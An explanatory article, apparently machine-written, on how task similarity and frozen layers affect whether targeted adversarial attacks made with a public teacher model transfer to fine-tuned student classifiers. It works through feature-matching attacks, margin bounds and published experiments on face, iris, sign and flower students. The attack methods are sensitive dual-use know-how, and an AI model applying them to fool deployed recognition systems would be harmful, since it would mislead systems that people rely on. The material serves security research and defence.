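# How the similarity of teacher and student tasks affects whether targeted adversarial attacks transfer

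## Teacher models, student models and the meaning of task similarity

Transfer learning builds a machine learning model by adapting an existing one. A developer takes a teacher, which is a model that someone else trained on a large dataset, and adjusts it to a new task with a much smaller dataset. The adjusted model is the student. This saves a great deal of computing. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) notes that Google's image classifier InceptionV3, a common teacher, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled images. Adapting published models is also very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and traced family trees that link adapted models to their parents. One IBM language model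 had 146 descendants, some retrained and others only compressed.

Attackers can download a published teacher model as easily as developers can, and anyone who has it knows a good deal about the students built from it, even when those students are private. An attacker can use that knowledge to alter an input, such as a photograph, so that a student gives a wrong answer or, more dangerously, a specific wrong answer the attacker chose. How often this works depends partly on how similar the teacher's and student's tasks are, but tasks that are similar in one way may be completely different in another.

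### How a student copies a teacher

Wang and colleagues built one of their student models from a teacher called VGG-Face, a 16-layer neural network trained on 2.6 million images to tell 2,622 people apart. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. The numbers at an inner layer are the network's features. Early layers detect lines and edges, and later ones detect more complex patterns. The last layer, called the output layer, turns the final features into one score per person, and the person with the highest score is the model's answer.

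The student had to recognise 65 different people. The researchers copied the teacher's first 15 layers together with their weights, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. They replaced the sixteenth layer, whose 2,622 scores were useless for the new task, with a new layer that had 65 scores. Then they trained the student on 90 photographs of each person. Even with only ten photographs per person, a student built this way identified 93.47 percent of its test images, while a network of the same design that started from random weights did little better than guessing.

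A developer can freeze some of the copied layers, which means keeping them fixed during training. If the first K of a student's N layers are frozen, training changes only the last N − K. A developer can adapt a teacher in three ways, which differ in K. The first is to retrain only the last layer (K = N − 1), which for the face student means freezing 15 layers. The second is to retrain several of the later layers and freeze the rest. The third is to retrain every layer (K = 0), using the teacher's weights only as a starting point.

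Wang and colleagues tried all three on four students. The table gives each student's accuracy on unaltered test images, with the number of frozen layers in brackets where several layers were trainable.

| Student's task | Teacher's task | Last layer retrained | Later layers retrained | Everything retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | 2,622 other faces | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16) | 75.85% |
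| 1,000 irises | Everyday objects | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | Everyday objects | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| 102 flowers | Everyday objects | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err, although to a person it still looks like a normal input. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the perturbation budget is the largest difference that the attacker allows. For an original image x and an altered image x′, a common way to write the limit is

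‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, follow common practice and set ε to 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Budgets vary a good deal between studies, and a larger one makes an attack easier. The face experiment used another measure altogether, DSSIM, which runs from 0 for identical images to 1 and tracks how much distortion a person would notice.

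Suppose the attacker starts from a photograph of Anna, one of the 65 people. An untargeted attack succeeds if the student classifies the altered photograph as anyone but Anna, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the student classifies it as a specific person the attacker chose beforehand, say Boris. The error rate is the share of altered images that the student misclassifies, and the targeted success rate is the share that it assigns to the chosen class. Papers often call both measures the attack success rate, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

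An adversarial example transfers when an attacker makes it with one model and it also works on another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) defines transfer precisely. Both models must classify the original image correctly, and the first must assign the altered image to the chosen class c. If the second model also classifies the altered image as c, the targeted attack has transferred. If it assigns the image to a different wrong class, the attack has transferred only as an untargeted one.

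Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. In an early test, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that a second model rarely gave altered images the target label. Even when the target only had to be among that model's five highest-scoring classes, the best match rate was 10 percent. Attacks have improved since. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) put some of the highest targeted transfer rates between models with identical classes at about 50 percent.

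Error rate and targeted success rate can also differ widely within one experiment. In a test with 15 classes, Inkawhich and colleagues tried to make models classify images as "large vehicle". One version of the attack produced an error rate of 59.9 percent and a targeted success rate of 2.1 percent. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, the targeted success rate would have been about 4.3 percent, so the attack caused many errors but showed no sign of directing them toward the target.

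### Baseline rates

The baseline rate is the targeted success rate that a useless attack would get. An attack that makes the student answer at random will hit the target 10 percent of the time if the student has ten equally common classes, but only 0.1 percent of the time if it has 1,000. A success rate of 10 percent is therefore a failure in the first case and a strong result in the second, where it is a hundred times the baseline.

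*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters an image until its features resemble those of a chosen target image. On two datasets with ten classes each, the attack achieved targeted success rates between 73 and 100 percent against six teachers. When the measure of resemblance was replaced with one unsuited to the purpose, the rates fell to between 9.5 and 12 percent, about what would be expected with ten classes and no attack.

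An attack can score at the baseline even if the student's answers are not random. If it pushes every image into one fixed class whatever the target, it scores 100 percent for that class and zero for the others, an average of 10 percent. An attack with no effect can also reach the baseline. In the experiments of Lei and colleagues, it would have scored roughly 10 percent because about a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues started only from images that the attacked model classified correctly and left out images of the target class, so an attack with no effect would have scored zero.

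Ordinary mistakes raise the baseline for some targets more than for others. Ozbulak and colleagues studied how models misclassified transferred adversarial examples made from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In 71 percent of cases, the wrong class was already among the attacked model's top five predictions for the unaltered image. If errors were spread evenly across the classes, the figure would be about 0.4 percent. Of the examples made from dog images, 84.6 percent were classified as another breed of dog. An attacker who aims to have one terrier classified as another may therefore succeed only because the model confuses similar breeds, so dividing one by the number of classes understates the baseline for such a pair.

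### Three parts of task similarity

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, divide what a student takes from a teacher into the domain, which is the kind of input and its distribution, and the learning task, which includes the set of labels. Two models can share either without the other. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, also distinguish sharing classes from sharing training examples.

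Label overlap is the extent to which two models have the same output classes. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to grade patients' pain from their facial expressions. An attacker who wants to fool the hospital into prescribing drugs could collect faces and train a similar model, but would probably not guess the hospital's exact categories because medicine has many competing pain scales. Antivirus makers also sort malicious programs into families that differ between products.

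Data overlap is the extent to which two models learned from the same examples. Models trained at two hospitals could predict scores on the same pain scale without having any patients in common in their training data. Richards and colleagues measure overlap as the number of shared training examples divided by the size of the larger training set.

Domain shift is a difference in the kind of input. It is large between photographs of furniture and close-up scans of irises, and very small between two collections of celebrity portraits.

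In the face example, the domain shift is small because teacher and student both work on photographs of faces. Yet they share no labels, because Wang and colleagues removed from the student's dataset 18 celebrities who also appeared in the teacher's. ImageNet and Places365 show the opposite combination. Most of ImageNet shows objects and animals, while Places365 is a dataset of scenes, but they share about ten classes, including carousels and shoe shops. Calling two tasks "similar" therefore tells an attacker or a defender very little unless the factor is named.

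### How much of the teacher the student keeps

How much of the teacher the student keeps is a fourth factor, often correlated with these three but not a property of the tasks. In *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) give the usual rule of thumb, which is to retrain only the last layer if the tasks are very similar (as with two sets of faces), more layers if they differ somewhat, and all layers if they differ a lot. The face, traffic sign and flower students in the table fit that rule reasonably well.

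The iris student did best with only the last layer retrained, even though its teacher had learned to recognise everyday objects, which look nothing like irises. The amount of training data also matters. When Wang and colleagues cut the face student's data from 90 photographs per person to 50 and froze 13 layers, accuracy fell to 19.1 percent, but it stayed at 97.69 percent when they retrained only the last layer. A developer with little data may have to keep nearly all of the teacher's layers unchanged, regardless of how similar the tasks are.

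Developers sometimes choose how many layers to retrain by following a tutorial. In 2018 Google's tutorial for building a flower classifier had users retrain only the last layer, while Microsoft's, also for flowers, had them retrain every layer. The number of frozen layers, K, also doesn't fully determine how much of the teacher the student keeps. A student with no frozen layers can remain very close to its teacher if training is short and changes the weights in small steps.

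If attacks succeed more often on students whose tasks are similar to the teacher's, the cause may be the similarity itself, or it may be that developers freeze more layers when tasks are similar. These explanations can be separated only by an experiment that varies either task similarity or the number of frozen layers and holds the other constant.

### Shared weights and separate training

In much of the research on transfer, the attacker trains their own model, the surrogate, and hopes that adversarial examples made with it will also fool a separately trained model, the victim. The two models may have the same design and even the same training data, but neither started from the other's weights, so they are not teacher and student.

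An attacker who runs an image through the teacher's first 15 layers gets exactly the features that the face student will compute, because the student has the same layers. A surrogate trained separately from the victim only approximates the victim's features, and how closely depends on how similar the features are that the two models learned. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) compared the two situations and found that adversarial examples transferred better to models fine-tuned from the attacker's model than between models trained independently. Results from surrogates and victims can suggest which kinds of similarity matter, but they probably understate how vulnerable a student with frozen layers is.

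"Teacher" and "student" have a second meaning in distillation, where a student learns to reproduce another model's outputs and need not copy any of its weights. The roles can then be reversed. In *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), the victim is the teacher, and the attacker trains a student to imitate it. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), the attacker uses both teachers and students to attack a separate victim model.

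### When the teacher lacks the target class

The most direct targeted attack changes an image step by step to raise the model's output-layer score for a class the attacker has chosen. An attacker using the teacher can't target Boris in the face student this way, because Boris is one of the student's 65 people but not one of the teacher's 2,622, so the teacher has no score for him. Ozbulak and colleagues' definition of targeted transfer doesn't apply here either, since it requires the first model to classify the image as the target class.

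An untargeted attack does not have this problem. The teacher will match Anna's photograph to one of its 2,622 people, and the attacker can push the image away from that answer, though this may not make the student err. Because of this problem, Wang and colleagues could run a strong output-layer attack on their teachers only in untargeted form, and it almost never fooled the students.

One of two ways around a missing class is a feature-matching attack, which uses a picture in place of the class. The attacker takes a photograph of Boris and alters one of Anna until the two produce similar activations in the teacher's inner layers. The attack succeeds if the student then gives the same output for the altered image as for the photograph of Boris. The attacker doesn't need a label for that photograph.

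The other way is to find a proxy class, a class in the attacker's own model that can stand in for the missing one. Inkawhich and colleagues ran ordinary images from their model's classes through the victim model and recorded its predictions. If the victim tended to classify lizards as snakes, they targeted "lizard" in their own model, hoping the victim would predict "snake". A strong match did not guarantee success, since the attack that scored 2.1 percent on large vehicles used boats as its proxy, and that pair was among the strongest matches they found.

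## Theory: when an attack on shared features must succeed

An attacker who has the teacher can compute the exact features that the student's frozen layers will produce for any image. The attacker can't see the student's later layers or training data, and often doesn't know its classes. The attacker can still be sure of the student's prediction under certain conditions, which depend mostly on how closely the altered image's features match the target's.

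### The feature-matching objective

Let T_K(x) stand for the features that the teacher computes at layer K from an image x. The attacker has a source image x_s, such as a photograph of Anna, and a target image x_t, such as a photograph of Boris. Wang and colleagues search for the altered image x′ that solves

minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖₂ subject to DSSIM(x′, x_s) < P.

The first expression is the straight-line distance between two lists of features, the second keeps the visible distortion below a budget P, and neither contains a label.

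The attack turns this limit into a penalty by adding λ · max(DSSIM(x′, x_s) − P, 0)² to the feature distance. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the budget P and grows quickly once the image exceeds it. With a large enough λ, an ordinary optimiser can then adjust the pixels step by step, and the result will respect the budget.

An untargeted attack takes slightly more work, because the goal of moving away from Anna does not give the attacker a specific direction in feature space. Wang and colleagues therefore try several target images, each from a different class, and keep the attempt that gets closest to its target. Five were often enough.

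### An exact match

The student's output can be written as h(T_K(x)), where h stands for every layer after layer K. If the altered image matches the target image exactly at that layer, so that T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), then

h(T_K(x′)) = h(T_K(x_t)).

For every class, the student gives the altered photograph of Anna the same score as the photograph of Boris. This is true for any h, no matter how many layers it has or what data and classes the developer trained it on. Label overlap and data overlap are therefore irrelevant when the features match exactly. The argument also works for networks with shortcut connections, which carry information past several layers at once, if the attacker matches the features at the end of a whole block.

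The guarantee applies to the target image, not the target class. If the student mistakes that photograph of Boris for someone else, it will also identify the altered photograph of Anna as that person.

The attacker must also choose a layer that the student has frozen. An attacker who is unsure of K can match an earlier layer to be safe, since images that match at one frozen layer also match at every later frozen layer. But this is a stricter requirement, because two images can differ at an early layer and still match at a later one.

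Wang and colleagues note that a perfect match is hard to achieve in practice, because the changes have to stay too small for people to notice. It therefore matters how close the match must be for the attack to succeed.

### An inexact match

Suppose the developer retrained only the output layer, and this layer is linear. The student's score for class j is then w_j · z, where z is the list of features and w_j is the list of weights for that class. (Adding a constant to each score would not change the steps below.) Let t be the class the student gives the target image, z_t the features of that image, z′ the features of the altered image, and r the distance between z_t and z′.

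The lead of class t over another class j, measured at the altered image, is

(w_t − w_j) · z′ = (w_t − w_j) · z_t + (w_t − w_j) · (z′ − z_t).

The first term on the right is the lead at the target image, or the score gap. The second term is the effect of the imperfect match. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot reduce the lead by more than r‖w_t − w_j‖. Class t therefore still beats class j if r is smaller than the score gap divided by ‖w_t − w_j‖. It beats every class if

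r < min over j ≠ t of (score gap between t and j at the target image) / ‖w_t − w_j‖.

Each of these ratios is the distance from the target's features to the boundary where t and j tie. So the attack must succeed if the altered image's features are closer to the target's than the nearest boundary is.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved the same inequality for defence in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. They centred it on the original image to show that no perturbation within the budget can change the student's answer. An attacker centres it on the target image instead.

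The attacker can compute r from the teacher alone, but the limit on the right depends on the student's output weights, which the attacker can't see. So even when an attack is guaranteed to succeed, the attacker can't know it.

The inequality also assumes a single linear layer after the features. If the developer retrained several layers, the attacker would need to know how much those layers can stretch distances. If distances grow by at most a factor of L between the features and the output layer, L · r replaces r. Nern and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, and they point out that computing such factors is intractable for neural networks in general.

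### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A student has only two features and two classes, t and s. An attacker alters an image of class s to make the student classify it as t. The target image has features (4, 0) and the altered image has (2.5, 1.5), so the remaining distance between them is r = √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12.

The weights are (1, 0) for t and (0, 1) for s. At the target image, t scores 4 and s scores 0, a gap of 4. The weights differ by (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the limit is 4 / 1.41 = 2.83. The altered image's features are 2.12 away from the target image's, which is below the limit, so the attack must succeed. On the altered image, t does score higher than s, 2.5 to 1.5.

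Now suppose the student has a third class, u, that closely resembles t, with weights (0.9, 0.5).

| Class | Weights | Score at target image | Score at altered image | Limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (target) | (1, 0) | 4.0 | 2.5 | |
| s (original) | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| u (close to t) | (0.9, 0.5) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.78 |

The smallest limit is now 0.78, below 2.12, so the guarantee no longer holds. In this case the targeted attack also fails, because u scores 3.0 on the altered image and t scores only 2.5. The student's answer is still wrong, so the image succeeds as an untargeted attack.

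The two cases differed only in the student's list of classes; the teacher, the image and the feature distance were the same. The outcome depended on how close the student's classes were to each other, whether or not the teacher shared any of them. By this reasoning, a student that distinguishes 102 kinds of flower should be harder to steer to one exact class than a student with a few very different classes, even with the same teacher and feature distance.

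An attack whose error exceeds the limit can still succeed, because the limit is set for an error in the worst possible direction. If the altered image had reached (2.5, −1.5), it would have been the same distance from the target, but t would have scored highest, with 2.5 against 1.5 for u and −1.5 for s.

### When fine-tuning moves the features

If the developer also retrains the copied layers, the student's features drift from the teacher's. Suppose no image's features move by more than d. If the altered image and the target image are r apart in the teacher's feature space, they are at most r + 2d apart in the student's, because in the worst case each moves by d directly away from the other. The attack is guaranteed to succeed if r + 2d is below the limit.

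In the example with only t and s, and with the score gap at the target held fixed, the attack is guaranteed to succeed up to a drift of about d = 0.35. A drift of 0.3 gives 2.12 + 0.6 = 2.72, which is below 2.83, but a drift of 0.4 gives 2.92. The attack might well succeed at larger drifts too, since there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to move the two images in exactly opposite directions.

Holding the gap fixed is a simplification, because fine-tuning changes the output weights and the target's features together, usually to separate the student's classes better. It may therefore raise the limit as well as the distance. The number of retrained layers doesn't determine d on its own, because d also depends on how long the developer trains and on the step size.

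Recent results on brain recordings fit the expectation that drift weakens an attack without necessarily stopping it. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes untargeted attacks that use public models of EEG signals (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) to attack private students built from those models. At a middle perturbation budget, balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, averaged 25.5 percent under attack for students that kept the public model frozen and 49.5 percent for those that retrained everything. At the largest budget, the figures fell to 21.6 and 42.7 percent. Accuracy under attack also depends on each student's accuracy before the attack, so drift may not explain the whole gap. The experiments did not measure whether errors went to a chosen class.

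### How often the guarantee applies

Nern and colleagues tested how often their condition holds. They used two teachers that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by including adversarial examples in its training data. One was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They retrained only the output layer for three new tasks and then attacked each student.

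| Teacher's data | Student's task | Images meeting the condition | Images that stayed correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 56.2% | 85.3% |

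Every image that met the condition resisted the attack, as the theorem guarantees. But in most cases, far more images resisted the attack than met the condition. With the CIFAR-100 teacher and the clothing task, more than four out of five images that resisted the attack did not meet the condition.

These percentages come from untargeted attacks on unusually robust models, with the condition centred on the original image, so they do not carry over to feature-matching attacks. However, the inequality is just as conservative when an attacker uses it. A feature-matching attack should often succeed where the bound does not guarantee success, so the bound is a poor estimate of the success rate.

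### Models that share no layers

Two models can produce the same outputs and still have very different features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) construct an extreme case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. The first network has features φ(x) and output weights w. The second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel, so both networks give the same output, w · φ(x), for every input.

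An altered image has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker could change the features directly, by adding δ to them, the output would change by w · δ in the first network and by w · Qδ in the second. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second network's output is equally likely to move toward the attacker's goal or away from it. On average, the second change is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first, where H is the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 1.2 percent.

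A pure rotation of the features would not weaken a feature-matching attack, because the attacker changes only the image and the rotation preserves the feature distance between any two images. The attack would be weakened if the victim's features responded to details that the attacker's model ignores, since two images could then match in one model and differ widely in the other. The example still matters for the drift bound, because two networks that behave identically can have feature lists that are far apart, which makes d large. Similar tasks and even identical outputs therefore do not imply a small d, which depends instead on copied weights.

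For separately trained models with the same classes, there is a bound of another kind. *TRS* (2021) proves that a targeted attack made on one model transfers to the other with a probability of at least roughly

C − k√(1 − S).

Here S measures how similar the two models' loss gradients are. A loss gradient is the direction in which changing the image's pixels would increase a model's error fastest, and S is 1 if these directions always agree. C and k depend on the perturbation budget, how often the attack fools the first model, how accurate both models are, and how smooth they are, meaning how slowly their gradients change between nearby images. Smoother models give a higher bound.

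S is the lowest similarity over all images and labels, so a single image with dissimilar gradients can make the bound too low to guarantee anything. The theorem also requires both models to have the target class, so it does not apply to the face student.

### Adversarial transfer and knowledge transfer

None of these results accounts for how similar two tasks are. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) come closest to a theory that does in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. They use knowledge transferability, which is how well a pretrained model can be adapted to a new task. This is a reasonable practical measure of how related the two tasks are. They compute it by freezing the pretrained model, training one new linear layer on top and recording the remaining error.

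They then compare the pretrained model with a reference model, which someone has trained separately on the new task, and ask how well adversarial examples pass between the two. They use two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1:

- α₁ is the change that a borrowed adversarial example causes in a model's output, divided by the change that the model's own worst adversarial example of the same size would cause.
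- α₂ is high if the outputs of the two models move in directions that correspond consistently from one image to the next.

Three theorems link adversarial transfer to knowledge transfer. The first gives an exact equation, using a fuller version of α₁ and α₂, for how closely a linear layer can make one model's gradients match the other's. The second shows that matching gradients imply matching outputs, and vice versa, although the data distribution may have to shift slightly between the two statements. The third shows that if a pretrained model can be made to match the reference model, it can also be made to match the correct answers, with an extra error no larger than the reference model's own.

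The theory relies on strong assumptions. Perturbations must be small enough that the models respond to them almost linearly. The difference between the two models' outputs must be smooth, and adaptation may add only a linear layer. The first theorem also uses a series of attack directions for each image, while α₁ and α₂ in the experiments use only the strongest direction.

The link between task similarity and attack success may also hold only one way when an attacker makes adversarial examples on the pretrained teacher and sends them to the student. Liang and colleagues show that this depends on how many outputs each model has. If the teacher has more outputs than the student's task has classes, as in the face example with 2,622 and 65, successful attacks indicate that the tasks are related. But related tasks do not ensure that attacks succeed, so an attacker who knows the tasks are related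 has no guarantee of success.

The reason they need two measures matters for targeted attacks. Their example uses two one-dimensional functions, f(x) = x² and a second function that equals x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. On inputs between −1 and 1, moving x away from zero changes both outputs the most, so the best attack on one is always the best attack on the other, and α₁ is 1. But on negative inputs this raises the first output and lowers the second, so no linear layer can turn one function into the other, and α₂ is 0. An attacker who only wants to change the output would always succeed here, but one who wants to raise it would succeed only on positive inputs.

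### Experiments on the link

To test their theory, Liang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five training sets with different mixtures of animals and vehicles and trained a model on each. They trained the reference model only on vehicles from a separate dataset, STL-10. They then used the five models to make adversarial examples and applied these to the reference model.

| Similarity of training data to the new task | Accuracy after adaptation | α₁ | α₂ |
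|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.00% | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| 25% | 45.68% | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 59.09% | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75% | 71.62% | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 81.84% | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Both kinds of transfer increased with similarity, but accuracy nearly doubled while α₁ rose by about 15 percent. α₂ rose mostly in the first step and then fluctuated. The support for the theory comes from a slight trend in five averages; across individual images, α₁ and the adapted model's error were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

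A second experiment varied the task. The reference model judged whether film reviews on IMDB were positive or negative. Of four other language models, one had learned to judge a different set of film reviews, one to judge Yelp reviews, one to sort news by topic and one to detect fake news. Attacks made on the film-review and Yelp models had α₁ values of 0.584 and 0.648, against 0.293 for the news-topic model and 0.150 for the fake-news model, a much larger difference than in the first experiment. But the two review models shared both their labels and a similar kind of text with the reference model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the text. The order also didn't quite match the theory's prediction, because the film-review model adapted best to IMDB but attacks made on the Yelp model had the higher α₁.

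Another test kept the tasks the same and changed only the network design. Five designs, all trained on CIFAR-10, adapted to STL-10 with accuracies from 28 to 78 percent, and the two most accurate also had the highest α₁ (0.538 and 0.614, against about 0.33 for the rest). The adversarial examples went in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the five others. Since task similarity was constant, the link between the two kinds of transfer must have come from the networks themselves, so a high α₁ is weak evidence that two tasks are alike.

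Liang and colleagues also intervened directly by adding a penalty while training the pretrained model, which pushed its gradients away from those of the reference model. As they raised the penalty from 0 to 2, α₁ fell from 0.394 to 0.370 and accuracy after adaptation fell from 73.91 to 71.62 percent. At a penalty of 5, both recovered slightly. α₁ and accuracy moved together, as predicted, but the changes were small.

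Liang and colleagues trained the image models separately, so the model they attacked shared no weights with the model they used to make the attack. The language models all started from one pretrained model, BERT, which may have helped attacks transfer between them. Liang and colleagues did not report a targeted success rate for any of the experiments. The results support a loose connection between related tasks and transferable perturbations, but they provide little evidence about whether an attacker can choose the student's answer.

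### From a distilled student back to its teacher

Attacks can also pass from student to teacher, as in *Model Mimic Attack*, where the student is a distilled copy of a private teacher. The attacker sends the teacher some images, records the probabilities it returns for every class, and trains a student to reproduce them. The attacker then makes an adversarial example on the student and tries it on the teacher. If the teacher classifies the example differently from the student, the attacker adds the failed example and the teacher's output to the training data and starts another round.

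The paper proves that some round must produce an example that transfers. All the adversarial examples lie within a fixed distance of the original image, so an endless series of them cannot stay spread out, and one must eventually land very close to an earlier failed one. The student has already learned the teacher's output there, so if the disagreement between the two models cannot change abruptly, they must nearly agree at the new point too. Once the disagreement is smaller than half the lead of the student's top class over the next, both models choose the same class. The proof requires both models to give the same wrong class, so it also covers targeted attacks, provided the attacker can make the student output the target class in every round.

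The conditions are strong:

- In every round, the student must reproduce the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly on every image queried so far.
- One limit must hold, over all rounds, on how abruptly the disagreement between student and teacher can change. Training does nothing to enforce it, and a student that has to fit more and more closely spaced points may need to change more abruptly.
- The student's lead for the wrong class must stay above a fixed minimum, although many attacks stop just across the boundary between two classes, where the lead is tiny.
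- The attack on the student must succeed every time. If no image within the budget fools the teacher, a good enough copy of the teacher can't be fooled either, so this condition effectively assumes that the teacher is vulnerable.

The theorem does not specify the number of rounds. It also requires the teacher to return full probabilities and, according to the paper, would need significant changes for a teacher that returns only its top class.

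In practice, the attack needed few queries. Against a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a small student found its first working adversarial example after an average of 32.8 queries. A larger student needed 530, and an even larger one needed 4,160. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a student with more capacity should be better able to meet the first condition. The small student started from only ten random images and can't have been a close copy of its teacher, so the mechanism in the proof probably explains little of its success.

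The result has limited bearing on transfer learning because it concerns distilled students, which always have the teacher's classes but may share none of its weights. The face student has the teacher's weights and an entirely different set of classes.

### Predicting the feature distance

For an attacker who starts from the teacher, success depends entirely on r. The value of r depends on the two images, the layer, the budget and the teacher's features, and no theorem predicts it from a list of labels or the name of a dataset.

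Dataset names can be a misleading guide to how similar two tasks are. Nern and colleagues calculated how far a perturbation of fixed size could move the features of an ImageNet teacher, averaged over a set of images. The figure was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on the scenes of Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The features of CIFAR-10 images moved almost six times as far as those of Intel Image, even though CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain dogs, ships and lorries, while Intel Image consists of places such as forests and streets. Nern and colleagues think the likely cause is resolution, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged to 256.

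In this case domain shift made the features easier to move, which could help an attacker. But the figures are for the largest movement in any direction, and a targeted attack has to move the features toward one particular image, which may be farther away to begin with. An attacker who has the teacher can measure r for any pair of images before sending anything to the student, but won't know the student's margins before trying the attack.

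## Comparisons of different student tasks

If attacks transfer better between similar tasks, a student whose task resembles its teacher's should be easier to attack. In an early comparison, published in 2018, Wang and colleagues attacked the face student and three others, which recognised irises, traffic signs and flowers.

### Four students under the same attack

Wang and colleagues built each student in whichever way gave the highest accuracy and then ran the feature-matching attack on it. They drew 1,000 random image pairs from the test images the student classified correctly. In each pair, they altered the source image over 2,000 small steps to match the target image's features. For the untargeted attack, they gave each of 1,000 source images five possible targets and counted any wrong answer as a success.

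The budgets in the table are limits on DSSIM.

| Student | Teacher | Frozen layers | Budget | Targeted success rate | Error rate, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face (other faces) | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 10 of 16 | 0.01 or 0.005 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
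| 102 flowers | ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Random pairs of source and target images are a fairly hard test, because some of the face pairs matched a man with a woman, or differed in lighting, expression or skin tone. An attacker who could choose a source image that resembled the target would probably do better.

A student that answered at random would choose the target class in 1.5 percent of attempts for faces, 0.1 percent for irises, 2.3 percent for traffic signs and 1 percent for flowers. The attack on traffic signs succeeded less often than those on faces and irises, but still about 19 times as often as random answers would. The attack on flowers essentially failed, with 11 successes in 1,000 attempts. If the student had misclassified 37 percent of the images and spread its errors evenly over the 101 wrong classes, about four images would have been assigned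 to the target class. Confusion between similar flowers could explain the other seven or so.

### The iris student

Targeted attacks had one of the highest success rates on the face student and the lowest on the flower student, as task similarity would predict, but the iris student was an exception. The iris and traffic sign students had the same ImageNet teacher. Despite the large domain shift from everyday photographs to iris scans, the attack produced the chosen class more than twice as often on the iris student as on the traffic sign student. The iris student also had 1,000 classes, all of them eyes, which should have made any single class harder to target. It resembled the face student only in having 15 of its 16 layers frozen.

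The results show that a large domain shift gives little protection if the student keeps nearly all of the teacher unchanged. This agrees with the theory, in which a close enough match at a frozen layer determines the student's output whatever the student has learned. The results don't show that irises are easier targets than faces, because the attack on irises had a larger budget.

Task similarity still had an effect because it influenced which layers a developer would choose to freeze. For faces, freezing 15 layers made the student almost 23 points more accurate than retraining every layer. For flowers, retraining only the last layer made the student 52 points less accurate than retraining every layer. A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore freeze nearly all of the face student, making it easy to attack, and none of the flower student, making it hard to attack. For traffic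 signs, accuracy was highest with ten frozen layers, but retraining every layer would have lowered it by less than two points.

The other reason to freeze layers is a shortage of data, which may explain why they were frozen in the iris student, which had only 16 training images per person. But it can't explain every choice, because the flower student did best when every layer was retrained, even though it had only about 60 images per class, compared with the face student's 90.

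A second flower student, which Wang and colleagues built by following a tutorial, gives the clearest evidence that freezing mattered more than the task. It used the same 102 classes of flower and the same budget as the first, but kept all but the last layer of a VGG16 teacher frozen. Targeted attacks on it succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for the first flower student. Both students' teachers had learned from ImageNet, so the tasks were equally similar, although the teachers also differed in design. Retraining every layer isn't a reliable defence, since another of their students remained easy to attack after brief retraining in small steps.

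### Other differences between the students

The four students differed in much more than their tasks and frozen layers. The number of classes ranged from 43 to 1,000. Only the flower student had a ResNet50 teacher, a much deeper network with shortcut connections. Wang and colleagues also trained it with a different optimiser, which could affect how far its features moved from the teacher's.

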